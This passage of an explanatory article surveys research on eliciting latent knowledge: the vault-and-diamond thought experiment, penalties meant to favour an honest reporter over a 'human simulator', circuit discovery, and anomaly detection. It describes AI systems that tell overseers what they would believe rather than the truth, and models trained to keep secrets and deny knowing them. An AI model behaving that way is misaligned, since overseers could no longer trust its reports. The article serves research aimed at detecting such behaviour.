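Demski noticed another weakness. A program may recognise only one situation. For example, it could answer 1 if the plan is exactly a certain 300-bit string and decline otherwise. Such a program needs about 300 bits plus a small overhead, so for L somewhat above that, the predictor has L-knowledge of every yes-or-no fact about every 300-bit plan, even facts it never computed. Demski argued that counting too much as knowledge is harmless for safety, because the reporter would still reveal everything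 the predictor knows. But it makes the reporter harder to build, because nobody can write a program containing a memorised answer without already having that answer. One remedy would be to require the program to give an answer on far more inputs than it could memorise.

The definition may also be too narrow. A program that is right 95% of the time when it gives an answer doesn't qualify, although a relaxed definition could allow for errors. Demski was more concerned that the definition might miss facts that a system uses in its plans. He imagined a vault that launches itself into space with the diamond inside while every sensor reading stays normal. He conjectured, without proof, that if a system's plans depend on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of that fact for a fairly low L. The conjecture holds in simple cases. If the vault sends guards to the roof exactly when it predicts a burglar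 there, a short program can recover the prediction from the plan. When a plan depends on many facts, it may be hard to recover any one of them.

### Whether the predictor's size limits the translator's

Paul Christiano replied to Demski that an arbitrarily complex translator need not be arbitrarily more complex than its predictor. A translator that was always a thousandth of the predictor's size would still grow without limit as predictors grew. Christiano also suggested a stricter meaning of knowledge, on which the predictor knows v only if it behaves differently depending on v and thereby lowers its loss. In that case v already plays a part in the computation, and he hoped that

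complexity of the translator ≲ complexity of the predictor + a term for the human's concepts.

Learning the predictor and the translator together might then be little harder than learning the predictor alone.

The main objection is that this covers only what the predictor explicitly represents. It comes from an argument that treats every possible question as a node in a "question net", with the predictor's own results at the base. The predictor may represent the positions of the diamond and the walls without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter has to add that step, and for other questions the extra steps can be arbitrarily complex.

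In the diamond example, the extra step for a box-shaped vault is only to compare three coordinates with six limits. These comparisons are part of what "inside the vault" means, so Christiano's term for human concepts covers them. For a harder case, suppose the predictor represents a 600-digit number on a screen, and someone asks for the last digit of its smallest prime factor. A short program can factorise the number and find the digit, so the bound holds for length. It may fail badly for running time, because no known method can factorise every number of this size in a feasible time. Yet on Christiano's definition, the factor counts as the predictor's knowledge only if the predictor uses it to predict. The objection therefore defeats the hope that a reporter could answer every question with little computation, though it might still report what the predictor uses that way.

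The trouble with Christiano's definition is that it may exclude the facts that matter most. In the toy vault, the predictor computes `image = max(z, photo)`. When a photograph is on the lens, the image shows a diamond whatever the value of z, so z does nothing to lower the loss on that input. If we apply the definition to each input separately, the predictor doesn't know about the theft in the only row where the human simulator is wrong. We could apply it to the variable as a whole, since z lowers the loss on other inputs. But a more economical predictor might not compute z when it isn't needed:

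```
def economical_predictor(taken, photo):
    if photo == 1:
        return 1
    return 1 - taken
```

When a photograph is on the lens, this program's trace contains no z. A reporter could still run the skipped line, which would take no more computation than the predictor does on other inputs. It would then report something the predictor could have computed but didn't.

The question-net argument also gives an upper bound for any particular question. We break the question into simpler ones until each can be answered directly from the predictor's state, then add up the program lengths and running times. Suppose that looking up the diamond's position and looking up the walls each take a program of length 20 and 4 steps, and that comparing them takes length 30 and 8 steps. The total is length 70 and 16 steps, so the score is at most 70 + log₂ 16 = 74. Any finite list of questions has a bound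 of this kind, and the vault's owners may need only a short list.

The argument derives the simpler questions from how a person would work out the answer given enough time, and it assumes that the predictor starts with at least as much information as the person. This works for questions such as long calculations. But a person can't tell from the footage whether a photograph hides a theft, however long they reason about it, so a person's method gives no bound for that question.

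### The cost of searching

Even when a translator with a low score exists, finding it may take far longer than running it. The simplest method is to try every program in order of K + log₂ T. There are at most 2ᴷ programs of length K, and each can run for 2ᴸ⁻ᴷ steps before its score exceeds L. The programs of one length therefore take at most

2ᴷ × 2ᴸ⁻ᴷ = 2ᴸ steps.

Summing over all lengths multiplies this by at most about L, and that factor disappears in a programming language where no program is the beginning of another. For a program with a score of 74, the search could take about 1.9 × 10²² steps, or 600,000 years at a billion steps per second, even though the program it finds might run in 16 steps.

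Gradient descent uses the loss to adjust all the weights together instead of trying programs one by one, and it routinely finds networks far too large for exhaustive search. So the figure of 2ᴸ applies to exhaustive search, and other methods may be much faster. Demski observed that anyone who proved some search succeeds quickly would usually also have proved that the translator is fast, because the search has to run the programs it considers.

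Any search also needs a way to tell whether a program is the right one. Someone trying encryption keys usually has one, because wrong keys produce gibberish. The labels for the target variable v don't provide such a test, because they cover only the training domain T, where the human simulator is also right. A search that stops at the first program to fit the labels will return the human simulator if its score is lower than the honest reporter's.

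### Penalties during training

Training could still favour the direct translator if it gave dishonest reporters a worse score for some reason other than their answers. One would choose the reporter r that minimises

loss(r) + λ · penalty(r),

where the number λ determines how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties, on the assumption that the labels contain no errors, so only the penalty separates the direct translator from the human simulator.

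**Length.** The human simulator's length doesn't depend on the predictor, but the direct translator may have to grow with the gap between the predictor's terms and human ones, as in the Game of Life example. The simulator is then eventually shorter, even though it has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a method of inference, while the translator only has to define the concepts that the questions use. Training a separate reporter for each question doesn't remove the problem.

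One reply is that the simulated person should have AI assistants, which would make the human simulator longer as computing power increases. Christiano agreed that this has some effect, but he suspected that the simulator would stop growing once people had reached the best theory they could. If the translator's length had a known limit, developers could try to make the human simulator longer than that. They would have to be sure that no shorter program gave the same answers as the assisted person. They would also have to exclude other reporters that are right in simple cases but wrong in complicated ones.

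**Running time.** The human simulator performs inference in the person's model for every question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage may increase as the predictor grows. But the translator could still be slow. The Alignment Research Center describes an unfavourable case in which each human concept depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's variables. With 10¹³ variables and a fraction of 1%, the translator would have to read 10¹¹ of them. The human simulator would then be faster if the training questions required only easy inference from it. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on running time more promising than one on length, if developers can find training questions that are hard for the human simulator and easy for the translator. Questions about encrypted messages would not help, because neither reporter can read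 them.

**Reading late results.** Penalising all the computation that leads up to the values a reporter reads is meant to favour the translator over the human simulator, but it can favour another dishonest reporter. The human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can stop once the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. But suppose a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter that stops when either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is safe can then answer earlier than the translator. The penalty favours this reporter if the shortcut ever saves time in training.

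**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator depends on how its own predictor represents the world, so it should fail when attached to a different one. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter according to the number of predictors it works with. A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. Even a huge predictor can have a short description, for example if it simulates many atoms that all obey the same few laws.

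One refinement is to find the smallest predictor that could replace the original without changing the reporter's answers in training, and subtract its size from the reporter's. The direct translator may need the entire original predictor, while the human simulator may need only the part that models people. Suppose the translator has 900 logic gates, the human simulator has 500, and the predictor has 800, of which 50 model people. The translator scores 900 − 800 = 100 and the human simulator scores 500 − 50 = 450, so the translator is preferred because its score is lower.

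Checking the predictor gate by gate doesn't help a dishonest reporter, because each gate checked adds at least one gate to the reporter's size and only one to the size subtracted. The reporter could cheat by checking only the predictor's total size, unless developers pad the smaller candidates with random gates. A more efficient check might also exist. Even without such cheating, the penalty fails when the predictor is small. If the predictor has 300 gates, the translator scores 600 and loses to the human simulator, which scores 450.

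Training could penalise a reporter whose answers are suspiciously inconsistent. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but only one leads to tampering that people can see, and the reporter mentions tampering only in that case. To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to invent a story that stays consistent across many inputs, which might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. How hard the story is to find depends mostly on the human's model, so for a large enough predictor, inventing it may be easier than translating what the predictor knows. They say this argument is far from conclusive.

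### Results of the 2022 contest

The contest for new proposals produced further ways to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Prizes went to proposals that overcame all previously published counterexamples, and the organisers then described new ones.

A popular idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers carry useful information about that state, but a dishonest reporter can also convey information by varying its wording or by using its answers to questions that people can't settle as a code. Requiring consistent "yes" or "no" answers makes such codes harder to construct. The remaining counterexample assumes that the reporter can still encode information efficiently in its choice among the possible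 worlds that fit the footage. The organisers considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

Other proposals ran into different problems:

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The human simulator gives one answer for all worlds with the same footage | The reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the footage |
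| Require similar answers for similar states | If a screen covers the lens ever faster, the human simulator's answer flips once the camera misses the movement | The state may consist of sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Let the reporter read only a few internal values | An honest answer may need only a few values computed before the footage | Fewer values may suffice to predict what people will believe |
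| Compress the state before the reporter reads it | Compression could discard what a reporter needs to predict people's beliefs | The best compression may keep only the conclusions that people would draw |
| Edit the state to change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | Honest answers should change together in plausible ways | The reporter treats the edit as a coded instruction and invents plausible answers |
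| Train reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors | Small updates may keep an honest reporter honest | A predictor may add a new way of predicting that is easier to cover with a human simulator than to translate |

These counterexamples describe possible predictors and reporters, and most assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation. They show that a penalty doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often it would fail on real networks. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

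Penalties that work only sometimes could still help if developers train many reporters and reject a plan when any of them reports a theft. The Alignment Research Center thinks even one direct translator in such a group would provide most of the benefit. Requiring the reporters to agree on a theft before rejecting a plan would be less useful, because the human simulators could outvote the direct translator.

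### Choosing a reporter without looking at the predictor

Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, identified a more general limitation of penalties on a reporter's length or structure. He argued that a selection process that ignores the predictor cannot find the direct translator in the worst case. The training data rules out some reporters, and the process picks one of the rest. If two predictors need different translators and both translators fit the data, the process picks the same reporter for both predictors and is wrong for at least one.

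The toy vault can illustrate this with two predictors that differ in how they compute an internal bit w.

```
def predictor_a(taken, photo):
    w = 1 - taken
    image = max(w, photo)
    return w, photo, image

def predictor_b(taken, photo):
    w = (1 - taken) ^ photo      # flipped if there is a photograph
    image = max(w, photo)
    return w, photo, image
```

The reporter can read all three values. Suppose that the training data contains only the two rows without a photograph.

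| taken | photo | diamond in vault | w in A | w in B | image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The direct translator is `return w` for A and `return w ^ photo` for B. A and B have identical internal values and outputs in the training rows, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. With a photograph on the lens, w = 0 means the diamond is gone in A but safe in B, so no single reporter is right for both. A length penalty would select the shorter `return w`, which is right for A and wrong for B.

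According to one explanation of Gao's argument, the direct translator for one predictor would act as a human simulator for another. A critic objected that it would more likely produce nonsense. The toy example supports the critic, because `return w` attached to B reports a theft when the diamond is safe behind a photograph and reports safety when the diamond is gone. But a reporter that produces nonsense also fails, so the objection doesn't show that a selection process can ignore the predictor.

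A more serious limitation is that Gao's argument works only if two predictors' internal values match throughout training. Developers normally train a reporter on the internal values of the predictor they want to question, and most differences between real predictors would show up in those values. Like the theorem of Friedl and colleagues on behavioural feedback, Gao's argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't give a probability of failure.

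It also doesn't apply to a process that reads the predictor's code. In B, the line that defines w shows that `w ^ photo` equals `1 - taken`, so such a process could choose the right reporter without another label. A trained network has no such line, so the process would first have to work out which of the network's internal values corresponds to w, and for some computations there may be no efficient way to do that.

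## Locating a variable inside a trained network

A trained network might spread a single bit, such as z in the toy vault, over thousands of activations (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input), and nobody knows in advance which ones. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, often start by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. If the circuit is small enough to understand, they may recognise one of its values as the target variable v. But small circuits can be very hard to find, and a search method with too much freedom will appear to find v even in networks that never compute it.

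### What a circuit leaves out

Researchers test whether a component matters by *ablating* it, which means replacing its value with a constant such as zero. A circuit is *sufficient* for a set of inputs if ablating everything outside the circuit doesn't change the network's output on any of them.

The toy vault computes `image = max(z, photo)`. On the three training rows, z alone is sufficient, because setting `photo` to zero doesn't change the image. Someone who studied only these rows would conclude that the camera shows whether the diamond is in the vault. On the row with the hidden theft, which is the most important input, `photo` alone is sufficient, so the smallest circuit that explains the image leaves out z, the variable that records the theft. Only a circuit that works on all four rows has to contain both variables.

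### The complexity of finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks made of successive layers of neurons, which are also a component of transformers. A *local* query concerns only some given inputs, and a *global* query concerns every possible input. These are some of their results, with k as a limit on the number of neurons:

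| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that give other inputs the output of input y when their activations come from a run on y ("patching") | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
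| Confirm that ablating up to k neurons from a given set H never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits of at most k neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | polynomial time | open |
| Find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | polynomial time | open |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "Is there a C such that, for every x, a quick check succeeds?", where in this case C is a circuit and x is an input. We can check a proposed small local circuit by running it on the given inputs. There is no such quick check for a proposed global circuit, because confirming that it agrees with the network on every input is itself a coNP problem, like confirming that a reporter tracks. Satisfiability solvers can therefore help with local circuits, but most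 complexity theorists believe that the global problem can't be efficiently translated into a satisfiability problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes tests on a dataset and then fails on other inputs, as the circuit containing only z does.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is *W[1]-hard*, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can limit the exponential part of its running time to a factor that depends only on the circuit's size. Such an algorithm might take 2ᵏ × n steps to find a circuit of k neurons in a network of n, which is about a million steps for k = 10 and n = 1,000. By contrast, there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,000, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 8 million years. The result holds even if only the width of the hidden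 layers grows, while the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the circuit itself all stay small.

Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty either. For the sufficient-circuit, ablation and patching queries, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user wants. They also rule out three kinds of randomised or mostly correct algorithm. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation doesn't by itself exclude a method that finds circuits at most, say, ten times the minimum size, but a circuit that large might be too large to understand.

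*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) earlier proved PSPACE-hardness for a model in which each neuron either fires or stays silent at each time step. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, so PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as those in the table.

### Searches that are fast

The fast search for a sufficient circuit returns what Adolfi and colleagues call a *quasi-minimal* circuit. The full network gives the right output and, in any interesting case, an empty one doesn't. So if the neurons are removed one by one, in any order, at some point removing a single neuron turns a working circuit into a broken one. Binary search finds such a point with about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit might still contain almost the entire network, since only one of its neurons has to be necessary.

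Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of an automated tool that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. The tool tests a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard queries in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The circuits it finds can therefore look informative and still contain many unnecessary components.

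They also argue that the evidence so far counts against the hope that trained networks have a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find. This claim is weaker than their theorems because the failures of existing tools suggest only that those tools are inadequate. A better tool might succeed on the same networks, as satisfiability solvers do on many large formulas.

The other fast query looks for *gnostic neurons*, which respond to one concept. It takes a list of inputs where the diamond is safe and a list where it is gone, and checks every neuron against both. But people have to supply the lists. In the toy vault, if the lists contain only the training rows, z and the image bit pass equally well, so the search doesn't distinguish the target variable from what people would believe.

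### Circuits with proofs

A circuit that agrees with the network on a thousand test images may fail on an image between two of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace such tests with proofs. Let f_G(x) be the network's output, f_C(x) the circuit's output with everything else held at fixed values, and Z a region of inputs around some chosen examples. Their first guarantee is

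‖f_C(x) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in Z,

where δ is a stated tolerance. To prove it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a standard verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs.

Their other guarantee concerns the values held fixed outside the circuit. Zero is an arbitrary choice for these values, and a neuron may never produce it in normal use. So they require the circuit to give nearly the right output on the chosen examples when the rest of the network is fixed at any values it could take on inputs from Z.

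They also want the circuit to be small, and they distinguish four meanings of "small". Their example is a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means the same as `^` in the earlier code. The output combines all six components with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides agreeing with the network | Example | Tests needed for n components |
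|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks it | all six | about log n |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | about n, under an extra condition |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ | exponentially many in the worst case |

The obvious method goes through the components once and removes each one that the circuit can do without. In the example, this removes only v₆ and leaves five components, none of which can be removed alone, although v₁ is enough by itself. Repeating the process until no single component can be removed always gives a locally minimal circuit, but without further assumptions it guarantees nothing better. Each test calls a verifier, which may itself take exponential time. With 1,000 components, finding a locally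 minimal circuit could take around a million calls, while checking every possible circuit would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The extra condition is *monotonicity*, which means adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The example violates it because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together don't. Under monotonicity, a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if three requirements are met: the circuit has both guarantees, the fixed values cover at least the region Z, and values that different components can take separately can also occur together in any combination. The last requirement is hard to meet because activations in a trained network are usually correlated.

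Monotonicity also lets us search for the smallest circuit using *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes a component from every blocking set. Finding it is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often find it. Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three components to get a lower limit on circuit size, and some circuits from the single-pass method matched that limit.

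The method was tested on small image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition. For MNIST (handwritten digits), the components were neurons. For the other datasets, they were filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same pattern across an image. The table compares a single pass that tests sampled inputs with a single pass that proves agreement over the region.

| Dataset | Average circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, sampled / proved |
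|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 / 612 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 / 2,971 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 / 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 seconds |

All the proved circuits held throughout the region, as their proofs guaranteed. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, but took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find. When Hadad and colleagues instead varied the values outside the circuit, between 33% and 63% of the circuits from standard methods held. The researchers acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

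Proofs of this kind show that a circuit reproduces the network's output near certain inputs. Someone still has to identify which value inside the circuit, if any, represents the diamond.

### Maps that find every variable

Researchers can start from a hypothesis about the algorithm instead of from components. One hypothesis might be that the network computes whether the diamond is in the vault, and then combines this with whether a photograph is on the lens. *Causal abstraction* tests such a hypothesis by intervening on the network. For example, if a certain neuron is thought to hold z, researchers run the network on a plan with a visible theft, but replace that neuron's value with its value from a run where the diamond is safe. If the hypothesis is right, the image should now show a diamond. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

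Since z may not correspond to a single neuron, researchers first apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns each layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold z. Most work uses linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem is that every algorithm for a task then matches every network for that task perfectly, under five assumptions:

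- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map succeeds by running the algorithm itself. Each layer's activations identify the input, so the map can work out the input, compute z from it, and put z in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map converts the new coordinates into activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires. In the enlarged vault, such a map could "find" the theft in a layer that merely copies the plan, although nothing in the network had calculated what the plan would do. Demski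 called this probabilistic knowledge.

The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether training finds such maps. In one task, the input is a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

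With a complex map, the algorithm matched networks of every size perfectly, even when their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The algorithm could also be aligned, though less accurately, with fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. These cases violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also arises in practice for networks outside the theorem's scope. In a separate task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a small random network.

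The maps had low accuracy, however, when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map that had found a real variable for name order should have worked for any names, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches. For the vault, the most useful new inputs would be hidden thefts. But predicting the effect of a swap requires the true value of z on the inputs involved, and nobody has that label for hidden thefts.

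The other remedy is to restrict the map. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained language model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. This suggests they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself. Some evidence suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Demski's limit L involves a similar choice.

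Even a well-chosen restriction may not single out one answer, because several different algorithms can match the same network, as earlier work cited by Sutter and colleagues found.

### Experiments where the answer is known

Nobody can check a claim about a truly latent variable, so researchers build models that contain a known variable and test whether their methods find it.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) presents Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for answering yes-or-no questions from a model's hidden states without labels. The method looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1, as they should if the direction tracks truth. Working without labels avoids copying the labellers' mistakes. But a sensible person's opinions also meet this consistency condition,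 so it can't by itself distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". The paper considers several ways a model might store this knowledge. The model might represent each persona's knowledge only when that persona is present, represent both all the time, or keep a central representation of the truth and adjust its output to suit the persona. The last possibility would be the most convenient for eliciting latent knowledge, because a probe trained on Alice's answers could recover the correct answer when the model was answering as Bob. Simple linear probes often did this, particularly from middle layers.

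Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models that use a secret but don't reveal it. There are three kinds:

- *Taboo* models give hints about a secret word but never say it. There are 20 of them, each with its own word.
- *User gender* models adapt their answers to the user's gender but deny knowing it.
- *Secret side constraint* models receive an encoded instruction and follow it without disclosing it.

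Investigators could use black-box methods, such as having the model complete the user's next message from the opening words "The secret is". White-box methods included the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into the words they make most likely, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests a more general tool on the same secret-keeping models. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. Each question contains placeholder symbols. The researchers scale the activations to match the size of the oracle's own internal state at those positions, then add them to it. Training used about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions,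 answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and predicting the words before or after the activations. The training data included no activations from the secret-keeping models.

The oracle named the secret word in Taboo 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It scored 59% on the secret side constraint, compared with 52%, and also beat the white-box methods on user gender. The best black-box method, which does not look inside the model, did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks but not on the other two.

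A harder test used models trained on invented biographies of 100 people, with facts such as a favourite food. The oracle received activations from the sentence "My name is [name]" and had to state a fact about that person. Since the sentence contains no such fact, the oracle couldn't succeed by reconstructing the text. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly. One possible reason for the gap is that a model doesn't retrieve somebody's favourite food until a question requires it. The activations would then not contain the fact, as with the predictor that skips computing z when a photograph covers the lens. Karvonen and colleagues also suspect that the fact may be poorly encoded, because the models did little better than chance when asked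 about it in yes-or-no form.

The oracles often guess wrongly, and they were not trained to express uncertainty, so a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Karvonen and colleagues add that their models, each altered in one narrow way, are simpler than real ones. Oracles with such success rates could still help an investigator who can confirm a lead by other means, but they are far from tracking the variable.

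An activation oracle is also a reporter in the sense of the vault problem. It is trained on questions whose answers people know, and the experiments don't show what it would report about something people can't check. The Taboo result is encouraging because the oracle worked on models it had not seen in training. But the researchers planted the secret words and could recognise them. An oracle that would act as a human simulator in the vault might do just as well on all these tests.

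### Networks trained to be sparse

If ordinary networks are hard to analyze, developers could train networks that are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping only the largest weights in each weight matrix and forcing the rest to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on general text.

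Sparsity should also make the search easier. Suppose each neuron has at most D connections. Every useful neuron in a circuit must be connected to the output through other neurons in the circuit, so the search only has to cover connected groups that include the output neuron. There are at most (eD)ᵏ such groups of k neurons. With D = 4 and k = 10, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ groups, however large the network is. At a billion per second, trying them all on one input would take less than half a minute, compared with 8 million years for all groups of 10 neurons out of 1,000. This doesn't contradict the W[1]-hardness result, which doesn't assume that each neuron has few connections. Real sparse models may contain some neurons with many connections, which would make D large. The count also applies only to local circuits, since a global circuit would still need a proof that covers all inputs.

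*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The weights at zero need no explanation, so people could in principle account for a large part of a sparse network.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and interpretability. However, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), sparse training takes substantially more computation than ordinary training, and it remains difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The largest model in the secret-keeping experiments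 has 70 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many.

Developers who want to elicit knowledge from an existing dense model could train a sparse model alongside it. Gao and colleagues connect the two with *bridges*, linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's at each layer. They train the pair so that a computation can switch between dense and sparse layers and still predict text well. If z is easy to find in the sparse model, a bridge could show where to look for it in the dense one. Because the bridges are linear, they can't perform an entire algorithm as the maps in Sutter's theorem do. But good text prediction on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee that both models compute z the same way when someone has tampered with the camera.

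## Telling apart two causes of the same output

Circuits and alignment maps are attempts to find the target variable itself. If the vault's owners only want to avoid plans that hide a theft, they just need a warning when the predicted footage looks good for an unusual reason. A detector might give that warning without translating the rest of the predictor's state. By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on this weaker aim.

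### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a method with roughly these steps:

1. Collect situations without tampering in which the predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond.
2. Explain, from the predictor's weights, why it so often forecasts such footage in these situations.
3. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of good footage, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
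4. Reject the plan if it doesn't.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, no longer applies. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but this input may look normal, so the detector has to check whether the predictor reaches its output in an unusual way.

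The second step needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have. Suppose, for simplicity, that an explanation is a list of separate reasons, each with its share of the good forecasts. In 90% of these forecasts nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 9.99% guards stop a thief, and in 0.01% somebody has tampered with the camera without the owners noticing. The owners can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.1% of the forecasts. They call a set of reasons *plausibly good* if it covers at least 99.9% of the forecasts. Every plausibly good set has to include the two common reasons, but it can omit tampering. The detector rejects a new plan if some plausibly good set doesn't explain the plan's forecast, so it accepts a plan that relies on guards and rejects one that relies on tampering.

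This rule also rejects honest plans that work for rare reasons. If each of a thousand reasons had a share of 0.1%, the detector could omit any one of them, so it would reject every plan. The same would happen if a "reason" could be any collection of inputs, because the detector could always choose a collection that leaves out the new input.

A more serious problem arises when the vault's AI invents a good defence. If the training data contains no attempted robberies, the detector may find the new defence as abnormal as tampering. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. An explanation would then have to account for each reading on the new input, and the detector would check whether it also explains why the readings agree. With a new defence, both readings are good because the diamond is safe, which also explains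 why they agree. With tampering, the robber may have falsified each reading separately, so the usual reason for them to agree is missing. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a definition of explanation to test it with.

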